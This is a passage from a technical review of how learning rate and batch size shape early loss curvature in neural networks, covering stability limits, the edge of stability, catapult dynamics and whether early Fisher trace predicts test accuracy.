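The paper should also report how repeatable the measurement is. A researcher can save the weights at the chosen moment and take the measurement twice, with different random images and vectors. Random error weakens correlations, so if it accounts for half the variance of a measurement, a true correlation of 0.6 with accuracy will appear as about 0.42. Runs with the same learning rate and batch size usually differ little, so random error can make up a much larger share of the variance among them than across configurations. A measurement precise enough to distinguish learning rates may therefore be too noisy to show whether sharpness is related to accuracy among runs with the same learning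 rate.

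## How learning rate and batch size set early curvature

If a gradient step is too long for the curvature of the loss, it overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. The learning rate therefore limits how sharp a region a run can stay in, and small batches lower that limit. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues argued in 2020 that networks reach the limit early in training. If so, an early measurement of sharpness may mostly reflect the learning rate and batch size.

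### The stability limit

Take a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature λ, so that L(x) = ½λx² and the minimum is at zero. The gradient is λx, and one step of gradient descent gives

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηλ|. The distance shrinks only if this factor is below 1, which requires

λ < 2/η

At a learning rate of η = 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. With a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.9, so only 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1, so it grows 117-fold after 50 steps. In both cases the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum at every step.

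Cohen and colleagues show that a quadratic loss with many weights splits into separate one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. The sharpest direction becomes unstable first, so the limit applies to λmax. A momentum coefficient of 0.9 raises the full-batch limit from 2/η to 3.8/η.

### Why small batches lower the limit

Different examples curve the loss by different amounts. Suppose that example i has curvature hᵢ, that these curvatures have mean λ and variance s², and that all examples share the same minimum. A batch with average curvature h_B moves the weight from x to (1 − ηh_B)x. The average of a squared quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so

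E[x_new²] = [(1 − ηλ)² + η² Var(h_B)] x²

For a batch of B examples drawn without replacement from N, the variance of h_B is s²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)). The squared distance does not grow on average if

(1 − ηλ)² + s²η²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

This is the condition that Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues use, following a 2018 analysis by Wu, Ma and E. When the batch is the whole training set, the second term vanishes and the limit is 2/η again. When N is much larger than B, and the spread of curvature is proportional to its mean (s = cλ), the condition becomes −2ηλ + η²λ²(1 + c²/B) ≤ 0, or

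λ ≤ 2 / (η(1 + c²/B))

With η = 0.1 and c² = 10, the limits are:

| Batch size | Limit on λ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 |
| Full training set | 20 |

Batch size B strongly affects the limit when B is comparable to c², but has almost no effect once B is much larger than c². Dividing the learning rate by ten raises the limit tenfold at every batch size.

### The break-even point

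The curvature of a real network changes as it trains. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues assume that λmax rises while training is stable along the sharpest direction and falls when training becomes unstable. λmax therefore rises to the stability limit but not past it. They call the first time the left side of the condition equals 1 the break-even point. With a higher learning rate or a smaller batch, training reaches this point at a lower λmax. Because they also assume that gradient noise grows in proportion to curvature, the noise should peak at a lower level too.

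To test this, they trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The highest λmax was 26.27 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 211.17 at 0.01; the corresponding values of 2/η are 20 and 200. Sharpness peaked when the network classified about 60% of the training images correctly. As gradient noise neared its peak, single steps began to raise the training loss, as expected when training approaches instability.

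The runs with different batch sizes, described earlier, used a learning rate of 0.05. Gradient noise, measured with a common batch, peaked about half as high in training with batches of 10 as with batches of 100. Small batches make each training step noisier, but they led the network to weights where the gradient varied less between examples.

The results have the predicted order and roughly the predicted size. But both sharpness peaks are above 2/η, by 31% and 6%, while the limit given by the SGD condition is below 2/η. Estimating λmax from 5% of the images probably inflated the readings, and taking the maximum over a run tends to select readings with upward errors. Sharpness can also exceed the limit for a while, because an unstable oscillation takes time to grow. The experiment therefore can't confirm the exact formula. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was no evidence that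 SGD stays exactly at the limit given by this condition during training.

The same pattern in gradient noise appeared in a DenseNet trained on ImageNet for ten epochs, where only the learning rate varied. It also held with batch normalisation, which researchers had credited with smoothing the loss by itself. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance peaked at 12.05 in a batch-normalised network with a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 3.30 in a network without batch normalisation and with a learning rate of 0.01. Raising momentum lowered gradient noise, as raising the learning rate did. This fits the theory less well, because momentum raises the full-batch stability limit.

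Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues showed experimentally that learning rate and batch size control early curvature and noise. They did not test whether curvature or noise predicts accuracy, and left the connection with generalisation to future work.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues removed batch noise by training on the full dataset at every step. They called the steady rise in λmax below the stability limit of 2/η "progressive sharpening". When they approximated training with infinitely small steps, λmax in a VGG-19 (a deep convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 grew from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the stability limit throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. The limit at 0.16 is 12.5, about twice the starting sharpness, so a run at a practical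 learning rate has little room to sharpen before it reaches the limit.

In one small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction when λmax passed 200, and the oscillations grew as they do on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the training loss spiked. On a true quadratic, the loss would have kept rising, but here it began falling again, with frequent small increases, while λmax stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability.

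*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) summarises the accepted explanation, which Damian and colleagues proposed in 2023. Because the curvature of a real loss varies from place to place, oscillation adds a term to the gradient that moves the weights towards lower curvature. This term grows with the square of the oscillation's amplitude. Once λmax falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies down, progressive sharpening resumes, and the cycle repeats.

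Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate mid-run, from 2/200 to 2/300, to check that it was holding sharpness down. Sharpness started rising at once and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300. A network at the edge of stability has therefore not reached the highest sharpness its architecture and data would produce, and its λmax mainly reflects the learning rate.

### Batch sharpness

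With small batches λmax usually settles below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that settles at 2/η whatever the batch size. Write g_B for the gradient of one batch and H_B for the Hessian of the loss on that same batch. Batch sharpness is

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖²

where E is the average over random batches. It measures the curvature that each step meets on the batch that produced the step. In their experiments with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there, and λmax stopped rising at about the same time.

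At a constant learning rate, SGD keeps moving the weights because batches have different gradients and, in general, different minima. This jitter occurs even in flat regions and does not mean that training is unstable. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished jitter from instability by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size during training. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the change only made the jitter somewhat larger, but afterwards it made the loss surge, and λmax then dropped. Since λmax was below 2/η both before and after the change, λmax crossing 2/η cannot explain the surge.

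How far λmax stays below 2/η depends on the network as well as the batch size. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives the approximation

gap ≈ ηbσ²/(4a)

where a is the rate of progressive sharpening, b is the strength of the effect that pushes sharpness back, and σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction. This variance is proportional to 1/B. A fully connected network gave the readings quoted earlier, 207.8 on the full training set and 190.8 with batches of 50. With batches of 1,000 it settled at 207.4. For a convolutional network, λmax fell much further, from about 202 on the full set to 131 with batches of 50.

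The break-even formula can also fit these numbers. Setting c² to about 4.5 reproduces the fully connected network's drop at B = 50 and gives roughly 207 at B = 1,000, close to the measured value. For the convolutional network, c² has to be about 27. η and B alone therefore don't determine λmax exactly, though this is much less of a problem when comparing runs of the same network.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports that the gap shrinks roughly as B to the power −1.27, near the predicted −1, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law. They also found that adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients did not lower λmax, which suggests that variation in the batches' curvature matters as well as variation in their gradients. But their noise was either equal in size in all directions or matched to SGD's separately for each weight. Neither kind necessarily has the same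 variance as SGD's noise along the sharpest direction, so the experiment does not rule out the newer formula.

Sharpness also depends on a run's earlier schedule, so two runs with the same current settings can differ in sharpness. When Andreyev and Beneventano lowered the learning rate mid-run, λmax rose but settled below the level of a run that had used the low rate from the start. These experiments cover only image classification and plain SGD, mostly with squared loss and small subsets of the data.

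### Starting above the limit: the catapult

Some networks already exceed 2/η before their first step. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed that they can still train, in a process called the catapult. They worked it out exactly for a network with two linear layers of width n and a single training example whose target is 0. If f is the output and λ the curvature, then one step gives

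f_new = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ_new = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

When ηλ is between 2 and 4, the output at first grows at each step, as it would on a quadratic. But the second equation lowers the curvature, and it does so faster as the output grows. Starting from η = 1, λ = 3 and f²/n = 0.01, the equations give:

| Step | Curvature | Loss relative to start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.99 | 4 |
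| 2 | 2.95 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.79 | 49 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.9 |

The loss rises 83-fold, and by the time it falls, the learning rate times the curvature (ηλ) is far below the limit of 2. If ηλ starts above 4, both the loss and the curvature grow and training diverges. If it starts below 2, the curvature of a wide network barely changes throughout training.

In real networks, Lewkowycz and colleagues tracked a closely related curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix built from the gradients of the network's outputs. ReLU networks trained successfully at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, where λ₀ is the starting curvature, well beyond the simple model's limit of 4/λ₀. The temporary rise in loss lasted fewer than ten steps in their examples, so measuring once per epoch will miss it.

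They expected the flatter solutions to generalise better, but the results depended on how long each run trained. When every run had the same number of steps, a convolutional network and a Wide ResNet (a residual network with many channels) did best on CIFAR-10 at learning rates above 2/λ₀, close to the maximum. This comparison favours high learning rates, because a run with a very low rate barely moves from its starting weights, so they also compared runs with the same product of learning rate and number of steps. The convolutional network then had about the same test accuracy at every learning rate up to the maximum, and its accuracy did not correlate with curvature. The Wide ResNet still did best above 2/λ₀ when all its runs ended at the same lower learning rate.

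In deep, narrow networks, sharpness can drop early in training without a catapult (an initial rise in loss). Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, raised the learning rate until the loss began to rise in the first steps. In a convolutional network with 5 layers and 512 channels, this happened when the learning rate times the initial sharpness (ηλ₀) reached 2.82. In one with 10 layers and 128 channels, it happened only at 36.75, not far below the 48.5 at which training failed. At learning rates too low to make the loss rise, loss and sharpness fell together over the first ten steps.

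Kalra and Barkeshli divide training into four regimes: an initial adjustment, a plateau in sharpness, progressive sharpening, and the edge of stability. The first two are short compared with the others. They also found that the thresholds varied between random initialisations, and varied more in deeper and narrower networks. Measurements after ten steps and after two epochs may both count as early, but they can fall in different regimes and respond differently to the learning rate.

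### Warmup, initialisation and architecture

Many training schedules begin with warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero. As η rises, 2/η falls, and λmax can fall with it in small steps instead of in one catapult. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues showed this in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2022), using a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation. At a learning rate of 0.1, the network diverged within three steps without warmup, but with 1,000 steps of warmup, λmax declined steadily and the network trained without trouble.

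MetaInit, a method that adjusts the starting weights to reduce curvature, made the same network trainable at a learning rate of 0.1 without warmup. Warmup and MetaInit start from very different sharpness but reached nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 97.2% with warmup and 97.1% in the original MetaInit work. The effect of initialisation on sharpness can fade quickly. Gilmer and colleagues trained one DenseNet from weights adjusted by a similar method, GradInit, and another from ordinary weights with warmup and a cap on the gradient norm. Within a few steps of the GradInit network starting to train, the two had almost identical sharpness.

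Low initial sharpness did not guarantee stable training. Some of the networks began with sharpness below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and still diverged because sharpness rose rapidly in the first steps. Batch normalisation lowered the initial sharpness of the Wide ResNet but raised that of one DenseNet variant. Small changes in architecture could have large effects. A ResNet-50 with the standard order of layers could be trained on ImageNet at learning rates as high as 10, while versions that put normalisation and ReLU before each convolution started out sharper and diverged at learning rates above 0.5.

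Learning-rate schedules can confound comparisons of early sharpness. Two runs with the same peak learning rate but different warmup lengths will have different stability limits at step 500. Researchers who record only the peak rate may mistake the resulting difference in sharpness for a difference between the networks.

### Depth and the difficulty of the data

Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, explain several influences on progressive sharpening with a network that has one linear unit per layer. For an input x its output is

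(x·u) v₁v₂…v_{D−1}

where u is the weight vector of the first layer, the v's are single weights, and D is the number of layers. To fit the data exactly with squared loss, the product of the layers must reach a certain length, √Q. They call Q the difficulty of the dataset. It is large when the labels depend on directions in which the images vary little.

If all D layers are equally large, each has length Q^(1/(2D)). A small change in u changes the output in proportion to the product of the other D − 1 weights, and the square of that product is Q^((D−1)/D). The sharpness at the end of training with very small steps is therefore about

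λmax ≈ (σ₁²/N) Q^((D−1)/D)

where σ₁²/N is the mean squared size of the images along their dominant direction. For pictures of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, Yoo and colleagues calculated:

| Training images | Difficulty Q | Predicted sharpness, 2 layers | Predicted sharpness, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 365 | 231 |
| 300 | 1.70 | 1,017 | 1,193 |
| 1,000 | 44.44 | 5,243 | 16,391 |

More data makes the task harder to fit and the solution sharper. Extra layers increase sharpness when Q is above 1 and reduce it when Q is below 1. Yoo and colleagues tested the prediction on larger networks by training each one on 50 random subsets of equal size. Predicted and measured sharpness correlated at 0.99 in a five-layer linear network on CIFAR-10 and at 0.81 in a four-layer nonlinear network on pictures of house numbers. The training settings stayed the same in these runs, so sharpness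 reflected how hard the training set was to fit. Yoo and colleagues did not compare sharpness with test accuracy.

The model also explains some effects of the other settings. Larger random starting weights give a higher initial sharpness. In the two-layer version, SGD makes the first layer grow relative to the second, and this imbalance lowers the sharpness of the final solution. The extra imbalance from using batches instead of the full dataset grows with the square of the learning rate and, for small batches, with 1/B, where B is the batch size. High learning rates and small batches can therefore slow progressive sharpening before a run reaches its stability limit. Yoo and colleagues prove this only for single steps, but the simulated runs follow the same pattern.

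The effect of width is less clear. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening in wider networks with cross-entropy loss. Yoo and colleagues found no consistent trend with squared loss and left width out of their explanation.

### What early sharpness depends on before and after the limit

For many of the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on the full dataset, runs with different learning rates followed the same path until each reached its own sharpness limit. A run at η = 0.02 moved along that path twice as fast as one at 0.01. At a given epoch, a higher learning rate therefore gives higher sharpness if the runs have not yet reached their limits, but lower sharpness once they have.

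An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an epoch has 391 steps, and sharpness starts at 5 and rises by 20 for each unit of η × steps until it reaches 2/η.

| Learning rate | Limit 2/η | Sharpness at epoch 2 | At epoch 10 | At epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 21 | 83 | 787 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 161 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At epoch 2, the runs with the lowest and highest learning rates have almost the same sharpness, although the low-rate run has barely started to sharpen and the high-rate run has already reached its limit. By epoch 100, the higher the learning rate, the lower the sharpness. If test accuracy improved with the learning rate, sharpness would predict it well at epoch 100 and poorly at epoch 2, even if the relationship between sharpness and generalisation had not changed.

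Once all runs are at the limit, the break-even formula gives

log λmax = log 2 − log η − log(1 + c²/B)

If a forecast already uses the learning rate and batch size, sharpness can improve it only where runs depart from this line. Differences in c² between runs, earlier learning rates and measurement error all cause such departures. Some might be related to accuracy, but they are small compared with the effect of the learning rate. In the break-even experiment, changing the learning rate tenfold changed peak sharpness eightfold.

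Before sharpness reaches the limit, it can also reflect the starting weights, the architecture and the difficulty of the data, so it may help when comparing different networks or datasets. But in a search over learning rates and batch sizes for one network on one dataset, most of the differences in sharpness at a given epoch may come from how far each run has progressed, which the loss curve already shows.

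Sharpness can track calibration error, the mismatch between the confidence of a network's predictions and how often they are right, even at the edge of stability. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) found that the two rose, peaked and fell together on the training data in small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss. With SGD, their average correlation over training was 0.84 on training images and 0.97 on test images. With AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the correlation on test images was only 0.15.

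These are correlations over time within a run, so they do not show that sharper runs end up worse calibrated than flatter ones. An optimiser designed to find flat regions kept sharpness lower than SGD did, but its calibration error peaked at a similar level. Morosini and colleagues attribute the shared rise and fall of sharpness and calibration error to the margin, the amount by which a network scores the correct label above the next best. Small or negative margins allow both high curvature and poor calibration.

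Multiplying λmax by the learning rate η shows whether a full-batch run has reached the edge of stability. A product near 2 means it has, and a much smaller product means λmax can still rise. In the invented table, the products at epoch 2 are 0.02, 1.6 and 2. With small batches, λmax can level off well below 2/η, so the check needs batch sharpness instead of λmax.

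## Early Fisher information and test accuracy across learning rates

In 2021 Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues made the most direct claim that an early measurement predicts final accuracy. They compared the Fisher trace in the first epochs with test accuracy across learning rates and batch sizes. Earlier experiments had shown that training a network on damaged images for a time did it lasting harm.

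### Temporary blur and the Fisher trace

Achille and colleagues imitated a childhood cataract by shrinking each CIFAR-10 image to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging it back to 32 × 32, which destroyed the fine detail. To find out when blurring did the most harm, they also blurred the images for 40 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training. This reduced final accuracy most when it began at around epoch 30, and hardly at all when it began late.

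Networks soon recovered from a period of training on upside-down images or shuffled labels, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that images have no fine structure. Blur did more harm to deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) later found the same sensitivity in networks without nonlinear units, and traced it mainly to depth and the distribution of the data.

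Achille and colleagues also tracked Tr(F) in a network trained on undamaged images. It rose steeply at first, then fell once test accuracy began to level off. Tr(F) peaked around the epochs in which blur did the most harm. The norm and variance of the ordinary gradient, which uses the true labels, showed no clear trend. In networks that had seen blurred images, Tr(F) stayed high after the blur ended. Achille and colleagues suggested that the final sharpness may be a by-product rather than a reason for poor accuracy, because the early epochs had already largely determined performance.

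The match between Tr(F) and sensitivity indicates when in a run damage to the images matters most, but not how undamaged runs rank by final accuracy.

The learning rate also complicates these experiments because it fell by 3% per epoch. A network that first saw clear images at epoch 100 learned from them at 5% of the original rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the lasting damage with a ResNet-18, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended. This almost closed the gap in accuracy, and resetting to higher rates worked better than resetting to lower ones. Achille and colleagues had also found critical periods at a constant learning rate, but that rate was only 0.001, a fiftieth of their usual starting value. Much of the "permanent" damage therefore seems to depend on a low learning rate after the blur.

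### The 2021 experiment

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues varied the learning rate and left the images undamaged. They trained residual networks without batch normalisation, using SGD with momentum of 0.9. The ImageNet network used Fixup, which scales the starting weights so that the network can train without batch normalisation.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Batch size | Loss at which they measured Tr(F) | Seeds per learning rate |
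|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 256 | 3.5 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26 | 0.007, 0.01, 0.05 | 256 | 1.2 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-26 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 100 | 3.5 | 32 |

The early phase in this study ended when the training loss crossed the threshold, which took 2 to 7 epochs. Training continued to about epoch 50 on ImageNet and epoch 200 on the CIFAR datasets. For each learning rate, the study plots the average early Tr(F) against the average of each run's best test accuracy during training. Higher early Tr(F) went with lower test accuracy on all three datasets. Most runs reached at least about 99% training accuracy, so ranking them by generalisation gap would give much the same order.

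Using the best test accuracy reached during training makes every run look slightly better than it would at a stopping point chosen in advance, and the effect is larger for runs whose accuracy fluctuates more. This bias is unlikely to explain large differences between learning rates, but it could distort small differences between seeds.

They repeated the CIFAR experiments at a learning rate of 0.02, with batch sizes of 100, 500 and 700 for CIFAR-10 and 100, 300 and 700 for CIFAR-100. Higher early Tr(F) was again associated with lower test accuracy.

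In a separate illustration, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Tr(F) stayed fairly low at a learning rate of 0.0316, the best in their search. At 0.001, it rose sharply early in training and the network overfitted. They call this early growth and the poor generalisation that accompanies it the "catastrophic Fisher explosion". In their main comparison on this dataset, a learning rate 30 times smaller than the best one lowered test accuracy from 54.67% to 52.57%.

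Other networks lost more accuracy. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, lowering the learning rate tenfold raised peak Tr(F) from 51 to 148 and cut accuracy from 45.86% to 36.86%. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the peak rose from 24 to 52 and accuracy fell from 76.94% to 71.32%.

In the batch-size experiments, which used a fixed learning rate, large batches may have done badly simply because they needed a higher rate. Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, tuned the learning rate separately for batches of 128 and 5,120, and measured the average gradient norm on groups of 128 images for both. The large-batch runs still had an early spike in gradient norm on both datasets and ended with lower test accuracy, at 90.00% against 92.33% on CIFAR-10 and 66.45% against 71.01% on CIFAR-100. The association between an early spike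 and lower accuracy therefore held after tuning, though this comparison has only two batch sizes.

### Three points per plot

Each of the 2021 plots has three points, and each point is an average over all seeds with one learning rate or batch size. If Tr(F) and accuracy were unrelated, three points would still fall in the predicted order one time in six. If both were also normally distributed, three points would have a correlation of −0.9 or lower about one time in seven.

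The same pattern appears in five plots, so coincidence is unlikely. The learning rate is a more serious alternative explanation. A low learning rate permits higher curvature, and in the ranges tested it also gave lower accuracy. Those two effects alone would put the points in the predicted order, even if Tr(F) were unrelated to accuracy at a given learning rate.

The range of learning rates tested also matters. Well above the best learning rate, accuracy falls as the rate increases, while the limit on curvature continues to drop. Plots that include such rates would probably show accuracy rising and then falling as Tr(F) decreases, so a low Tr(F) would no longer indicate a good run.

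These averages cannot show whether Tr(F) improves predictions of accuracy once the learning rate is known. A model with a separate average for each of the three learning rates fits all three points exactly, which leaves nothing for Tr(F) to explain. Even a straight line in the logarithm of the learning rate leaves only one degree of freedom, so adding almost any other predictor, including a random one, would make the fit perfect.

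The 96 individual CIFAR runs behind each plot could provide a better test. For each run, one would subtract the average Tr(F) and average accuracy for its learning rate, then correlate the remainders. This would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about five times in six. The error bars in the batch-size plots show the standard deviation between seeds, but not whether the seeds with higher Tr(F) were also less accurate. Naik and colleagues' newer forecasting study does not fill this gap because it tracks a gradient signal-to-noise ratio and the growth of the weights instead of Tr(F).

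Seeds may also differ little in real accuracy, leaving little for Tr(F) to predict. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports repeated CIFAR-10 runs with one configuration, in which accuracy averaged 94.42% and some seeds exceeded 95%. But after long training, the runs in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half. Most of the difference between seeds was luck with particular test images, which curvature measured on the training data should not be able to predict. A null result between seeds would therefore not rule out a link between Tr(F) and real differences in accuracy.

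### Comparisons at similar or equal learning rates

A more informative test would compare runs that share a learning rate and batch size but differ in accuracy for some other reason. The closest experiment in the 2021 paper is in an appendix and compares two groups of runs, with similar settings within each group. On CIFAR-10, one group had batch sizes of 80, 100 and 120 and the other had 480, 500 and 520. On CIFAR-100, the groups had learning rates near 0.01 and near 0.001, varied by 20% in each direction. The experiment recorded Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, from epoch 10 onwards.

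The small-batch and high-rate groups were flatter and always more accurate. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues describe the trend in accuracy within each group as "not strong". This is their only comparison among nearly equal settings, and it offers little support for predicting accuracy within a setting.

It is also weak evidence against such prediction, because the settings within a group barely differ. If accuracy changes linearly with the logarithm of the setting, raising the learning rate from 0.0008 to 0.0012 would change accuracy only 18% as much as raising it from 0.001 to 0.01. Raising the batch size from 480 to 520 would change accuracy 5% as much as raising it from 100 to 500.

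Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, had already compared networks with larger differences in accuracy and found a relationship of the opposite sign. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same initial learning rate (0.1), decay schedule and batch size (128), but applied weight decay during different epochs. Weight decay in the first 50 epochs raised test accuracy by 1.92 points compared with using none, while weight decay in epochs 50 to 100 raised it by 0.24 points. Among runs that all reached 100% training accuracy, those with a higher peak Tr(F) tended to have higher test accuracy (correlation +0.92). The final value of Tr(F) had a correlation of +0.29 with test accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

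Part of the reversal may come from the scale of the weights. These networks used batch normalisation, so weight decay can raise Tr(F) by shrinking the weights without changing what the network computes. Shrinking the weights also raises the effective learning rate, η/‖θ‖². Golatkar and colleagues found a correlation of +0.96 between test accuracy and the average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs. A high peak in Tr(F) may therefore partly reflect small weights and a high effective learning rate.

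This result does not directly contradict the 2021 result, because the 2021 networks had no batch normalisation. Golatkar and colleagues also took the peak Tr(F) over a transient of about 100 epochs, instead of a reading after 2 to 7 epochs, and their correlation has its own confounder, the timing of weight decay. But their result does mean that whether a high Tr(F) goes with good or bad accuracy depends on which setting the experimenter varies.

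*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* describes a similar reversal at the end of training as a possible Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups differs from the trend within them. Flatter networks could look better when compared across learning rates and batch sizes, but with the same starting weights, optimiser settings and image order, adding regularisation consistently made networks sharper.

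The value of Tr(F) is also hard to interpret across architectures. At their best learning rates on CIFAR-100 without augmentation, the 2021 paper's DenseNet and Wide ResNet had almost the same peak Tr(F), 25 and 26, but their test accuracies were 66.09% and 53.96%. Differences in training history can also make sharpness hard to interpret. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) compares networks fine-tuned from checkpoints that had trained at different learning rates, measuring sharpness by the mean batch gradient norm at equal training loss. Networks from two different checkpoints had similar test error, though their sharpness differed by a factor of almost two.

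In *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), Liu and Gurevych compared early Tr(F) with accuracy on corrupted images. They trained ResNet-18 networks with most layers fixed at first, then released the layers one block at a time. This raised both Tr(F) and sharpness early in training, yet it improved accuracy on corrupted images. When they used Tr(F) to time the release, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.36% to 73.56%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 93.32% to 93.02%. The 2021 result would predict a drop on ordinary images, but this one is about the size of the variation between runs. Liu and Gurevych also divided Tr(F) by the number of weights being trained, so their early values compare different sets of layers, which could itself produce part of the rise in Tr(F).

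### Learning speed

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues argue that differences in learning speed do not explain their results. They measured Tr(F) step by step at two learning rates and also with three batch sizes, and found that large batches led to a much higher Tr(F). Because the peaks differ, a run with low Tr(F) has not simply passed through the same peak faster.

This answers the objection about how Tr(F) behaves, but it doesn't rule out learning speed as an alternative predictor. On CIFAR-10, a run with a batch size of 100 makes 500 updates per epoch, while a run with a batch size of 700 makes about 71. At the same learning rate, the small-batch run will probably reach a loss of 1.2 in fewer epochs. If small batches also give better accuracy, the number of epochs needed to reach that loss could rank the three configurations as well as Tr(F) does.

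### Whether low early curvature causes the better accuracy

None of these correlations can separate a confounder from a mediator, but another experiment in the 2021 paper gives slightly stronger evidence by making the later settings equal. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues trained two networks for 20 epochs, one with stronger implicit regularisation than the other (a higher learning rate on CIFAR-100 and a smaller batch on CIFAR-10). They then trained copies of both networks with the weaker setting, using different seeds. Copies of the network with low Tr(F) at epoch 20 tended to end in flatter minima, so the early phase had a lasting effect on curvature.

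The two networks differed in more than Tr(F) at epoch 20. The learning rate or batch size could also have changed the norm of the weights, or which images the networks had learned to classify. All copies within a group also started with the same early Tr(F), so the experiment effectively compares two early values. Changing Tr(F) while keeping the learning rate fixed is a more direct test, and in the same paper a penalty on Tr(F) raised accuracy at low learning rates.

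## What happens when early gradients are penalised

If large early gradients cause poor generalisation, shrinking them without changing the learning rate or batch size should raise test accuracy. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues tested this in 2021 by adding a penalty on gradient size to the training loss. Test accuracy rose in most of their settings, in one case by 13 percentage points. But the penalty also changes how fast a network learns and how well it fits its training data, so the gain may not come from a lower Fisher trace.

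### The Fisher penalty step by step

The penalty works on the same batch as the ordinary update:

1. The network predicts label probabilities for each of the B images, and the program draws one label ŷᵢ per image from them.
2. The program computes the gradient of the loss for the drawn labels, averaged over the batch.
3. It squares the length of this gradient, multiplies it by a coefficient α and adds the result to the ordinary loss, which still uses the true labels yᵢ.

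The network therefore minimises

(1/B) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + α ‖(1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)‖²

Minimising a gradient norm requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of computation. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues therefore recomputed the penalty's contribution only every ten steps and reused the latest value in between. Epochs took 9% to 69% longer than without the penalty, depending on the network.

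The squared norm in the formula averages to Tr(F)/B, so the same α penalises Tr(F) less as the batch size B grows. With α = 0.01 and B = 128, a Fisher trace of 150 adds about 0.012 to the loss. The shortcuts seem to do little harm to accuracy. On a small convolutional network, penalising the gradient of a single image at every step gave 79.7% test accuracy, against 80.0% when the penalty used the whole batch.

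This penalty makes the classifier's outputs respond less to changes in the weights. Making the classifier more confident does not, on average, lower the penalty. In the earlier truck-and-frog example, the squared gradient norm is (1 − p)² if the drawn label is "truck" and p² if it is "frog". A small increase in the output z changes these by −2p(1 − p)² and +2p²(1 − p) per unit of z. The program draws "truck" with probability p and "frog" with probability 1 − p, and it treats the labels as fixed when differentiating, so the two changes cancel on average. If the penalty used the true labels, fitting the training images would lower it too.

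### Results at small and tuned learning rates

The main experiment used a learning rate 10 times smaller than the best value found in a search, or 30 times smaller on TinyImageNet. VGG-11 on CIFAR-100 scored 36.86% without a penalty and 49.87% with the Fisher penalty, compared with 45.86% at the tuned rate. The penalty raised the small convolutional network's score on CIFAR-10 from 71.32% to 79.66%, and the Wide ResNet's on TinyImageNet from 52.57% to 56.73%.

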